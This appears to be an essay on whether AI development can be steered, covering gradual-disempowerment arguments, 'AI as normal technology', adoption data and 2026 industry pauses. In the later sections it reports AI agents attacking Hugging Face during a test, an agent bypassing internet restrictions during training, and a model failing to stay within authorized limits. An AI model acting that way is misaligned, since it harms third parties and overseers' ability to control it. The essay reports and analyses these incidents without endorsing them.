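Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets give people roughly what they want partly because people vote and shop, but also because institutions depend on people's work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers can spend because they earn wages. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders.

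AI that did this work better and more cheaply would weaken each kind of dependence. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, and their students later pay an extra $12 billion in tax. Even if the government cared only about money, it would fund the schools. If AI did most skilled work and the extra tax fell to $3 billion, the government would save $7 billion by closing them. Voters might still insist on schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund them.

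The nearest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that when a healthy institution tries to correct a failing one, the correction can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would relieve poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money while the government depended less on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of the profit lobbying against limits, as tobacco companies did for decades.

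Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and states to face similar pressure from foreign rivals. They cite Dafoe's thesis and draw a disturbing conclusion from it. Competition used to reward states that educated their people and gave them rights, partly because such people made better workers and soldiers. If machines do those jobs better, the same competition could reward states that neglect their people.

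This would be forced adaptation on a very large scale, and it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In the milder version, people are richer than today but have little influence. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they regard measures that limit AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. A country that adopted them when others did not would give up wealth, and the strongest economies might then be those whose people had the least power.

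### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that all the feedback in this account pushes in one direction. In it, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people also act on what they expect. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organize against it before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people anticipating very powerful AI rather than by its arrival.

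Jedlička is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protest and revolution. They argue that AI would weaken all three, since strikers matter less when machines can replace them and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. But their argument applies only once the machines are in place. Until then governments still need workers and soldiers, so opponents have most of their leverage early, when the harm is hardest to prove.

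Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, as it was when the oil was found. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Most have stopped working, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of their country's work, and that pensioners have children who work. No country has ever been able to do without its people's labour, so the theory has not been tested directly.

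### The comparison with electricity

The best-known opposing account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they explicitly reject technological determinism. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity as one.

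Their main argument is that a new method takes a long time to change an economy, because somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by attaching an electric motor to an old building, and the large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines.

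Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that comes too late to warn the doctor.

Slow change gives people time to act, but the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual, so slowness does not answer their argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection, accepting that AI may change things slowly at first but denying that this makes it like earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, and today hardly any factory could refuse to use it.

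The two accounts differ mainly over whether firms will keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will no longer be able to afford supervision.

Which of them is right could depend on how reliable AI becomes. Suppose a firm pays $20 to have a person check each job done by AI, the check catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs the firm $1,000. If AI gets 5% of jobs wrong, checking saves the firm an average of $50 a job. If AI gets only 1% wrong, checking saves $10, and a firm that keeps doing it will have higher costs than rivals that stop. If each mistake also costs customers $4,000, checking prevents an average of $50 of harm per job at the 1% error rate,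 but the firm will pay for it only if a court or regulator makes it bear the customers' losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They write that having a person approve every AI decision usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe method. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, backed by regulation where the market fails. They cite self-driving cars as an example of safety giving companies an advantage: Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

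However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where competition between states would be hardest to regulate. They also hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a model can harm other people before its maker releases it.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that better technical design cannot remove limits outside the AI system, such as laws and the need to experiment on real people. They therefore doubt that self-improving AI would change much, although they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself.

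### How far AI has spread

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely, depending on the questions asked and the firms surveyed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which about 78% of businesses used AI for at least one purpose. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) draws on a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Census survey covers many tiny firms, while big firms make up a larger proportion of McKinsey's sample. The Census Bureau also widened its question in late 2025, from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function, so older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones.

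The rise from 18% to 22% is quick by historical standards. If the ratio of users to non-users kept growing at that rate, as in the example of the looms, half of American firms would use AI in a little over three years. But a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, although it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That share is probably higher now, two years later, but counting users still doesn't show how many use AI heavily and how many only occasionally.

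Evidence on results mostly supports their view. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This suggests that writing code had not been the main constraint on software.

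Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Kulveit and colleagues had warned that firms would stop investing in human skills once they expected AI to supply them. Hiring fewer beginners resembles this, although the figure does not show why firms did so.

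Investment in AI has grown much faster than its use. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that goes into data centres for AI, and companies that have built them need customers to pay for them. Hughes would have called this momentum, and it may give the companies a reason to promote AI even where demand is weak.

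### Who held back in 2026

AI companies stopped some work in 2026 that they could have continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face attack with a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

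On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

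Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). But in February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

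On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

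Governments have demanded less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, as NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026). New York has gone further with its RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

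| Decision | Who decided | Cost | How long | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pauses** | OpenAI | Lost training time; no published figure | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Human choice, with competition keeping it short |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | OpenAI | Lost work on its best models | No end date given | Human choice |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra shelved** | OpenAI | Income from an October release | No new date given | Human choice |
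| **Anthropic's pauses** | Anthropic | Delayed tests and training | Several weeks | Human choice, with competition keeping it short |
| **The "Pace the Frontier" letter** | Amodei, with partial support from Altman | Little so far | Since 12 September | Competition, since it asks rivals to slow down together |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | State legislature and governor | Cost of compliance | From January 2027 | Human choice |
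| **Anthropic's dropped pledge** | Anthropic | A weaker safeguard for the public | Since February | Competition |
| **Capital spending** | Four large companies | About $725 billion | 2026 | Competition, then momentum |
| **White House accord** | Trump and six companies | Controls and audits, with no legal penalty for skipping them | Since 29 September | Competition with China, and companies' influence |

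The pauses count against a strong version of the claim that technology directs its own development, since OpenAI had a more advanced model and chose not to sell it. A follower of Ellul could reply that shelving the model was efficient because a model that ignores its limits is inefficient, but this uses "efficiency" as loosely as Ellul did.

The pauses are also hard to explain with a simple theory of competition. In the game between two states, each did better by going ahead, whatever the other did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back, although no agreement stopped their rivals from going ahead. Google announced a new flagship model two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI most likely held back because going ahead would also have been expensive. It already faced a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack, and another such incident could bring lawsuits and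 drive away customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this restraint, given their example of Cruise.

Self-interest of this kind leads a company to pause only over harms that it expects to suffer itself. None of these pauses was meant to protect people's jobs or political influence, whose loss worries Kulveit and colleagues. A company that replaces a million workers with a perfectly obedient system has no similar reason to stop.

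It is too early to say how far AI companies can restrain themselves while competing. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody has published what they cost. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which suggests that it did not expect the shelved release to deter them. Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its promise to do so, which shows that a written pledge is a poor guide to behaviour. But the company has not yet had to choose between a long pause and losing its place to a rival.

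Only governments can remove that choice, by making every company stop at once. Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". In late September, though, his government and China's agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Talks do not penalize anyone for going ahead, but the two governments are unlikely to agree on inspections without them.

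### Who says it cannot be stopped

Politicians were calling AI unstoppable well before these events. Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony. She found that people from the technology industry often presented AI development as unavoidable, and that senators repeated the idea. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told them that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. When experts called for a pause, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, replied, "I don't think it's going to happen."

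Blumenthal was right that the companies would not stop in 2023. But he led a committee that could write laws, so by predicting this he helped make it true, just as depositors who expect their bank to fail can help cause its failure. Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's case. Witnesses described AI as impossible to stop but warned that anything more than light regulation would hold it back.

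Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up, so her study cannot show how common the belief was. Dally was right that anyone can copy a published algorithm, just as anyone could copy PGP. But building the next generation of models takes vast data centres that governments can find and inspect.

Belief in inevitability extends beyond companies to governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a study of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which treated AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. According to the study, such promises can also produce a kind of lock-in, because governments feel obliged to deliver the future they have announced and investors want their money back.

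Oldenburg and Papyshev also claim that three opposing camps all present AI's course as predetermined: those who fear that AI will destroy humanity, those who want to speed up its development, and those who criticize the harm it does now. Judging by the texts they examine, one for each camp, this claim goes too far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the first camp, wants governments to be able to halt development. The Distributed AI Research Institute, in the third, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Neither demand would make sense if AI's course were already fixed.

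The historian Jill Lepore holds particular people responsible. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges (2026) interviews her about her book on what she calls the artificial state, or government by machine. She says it arose largely by accident during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but she believes that in the twenty-first a few men who run huge corporations are deliberately trying to replace democratic states with their own rule. She names Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, and traces some of their ideas to the science fiction they read as boys.

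Boyhood reading is weak evidence of a plan to replace democracy, and these men disagree about many things, including how fast AI should advance. Lepore is more convincing about who holds the power. The decisions to stop training in August and to start again were human ones, but only a few managers at OpenAI made them, and people outside the company mostly learned of them afterwards. Hedges reports that Lepore wants public oversight of these companies and thinks there is still time to change course. Of the nine decisions in the table, only New York's law went through an elected legislature.
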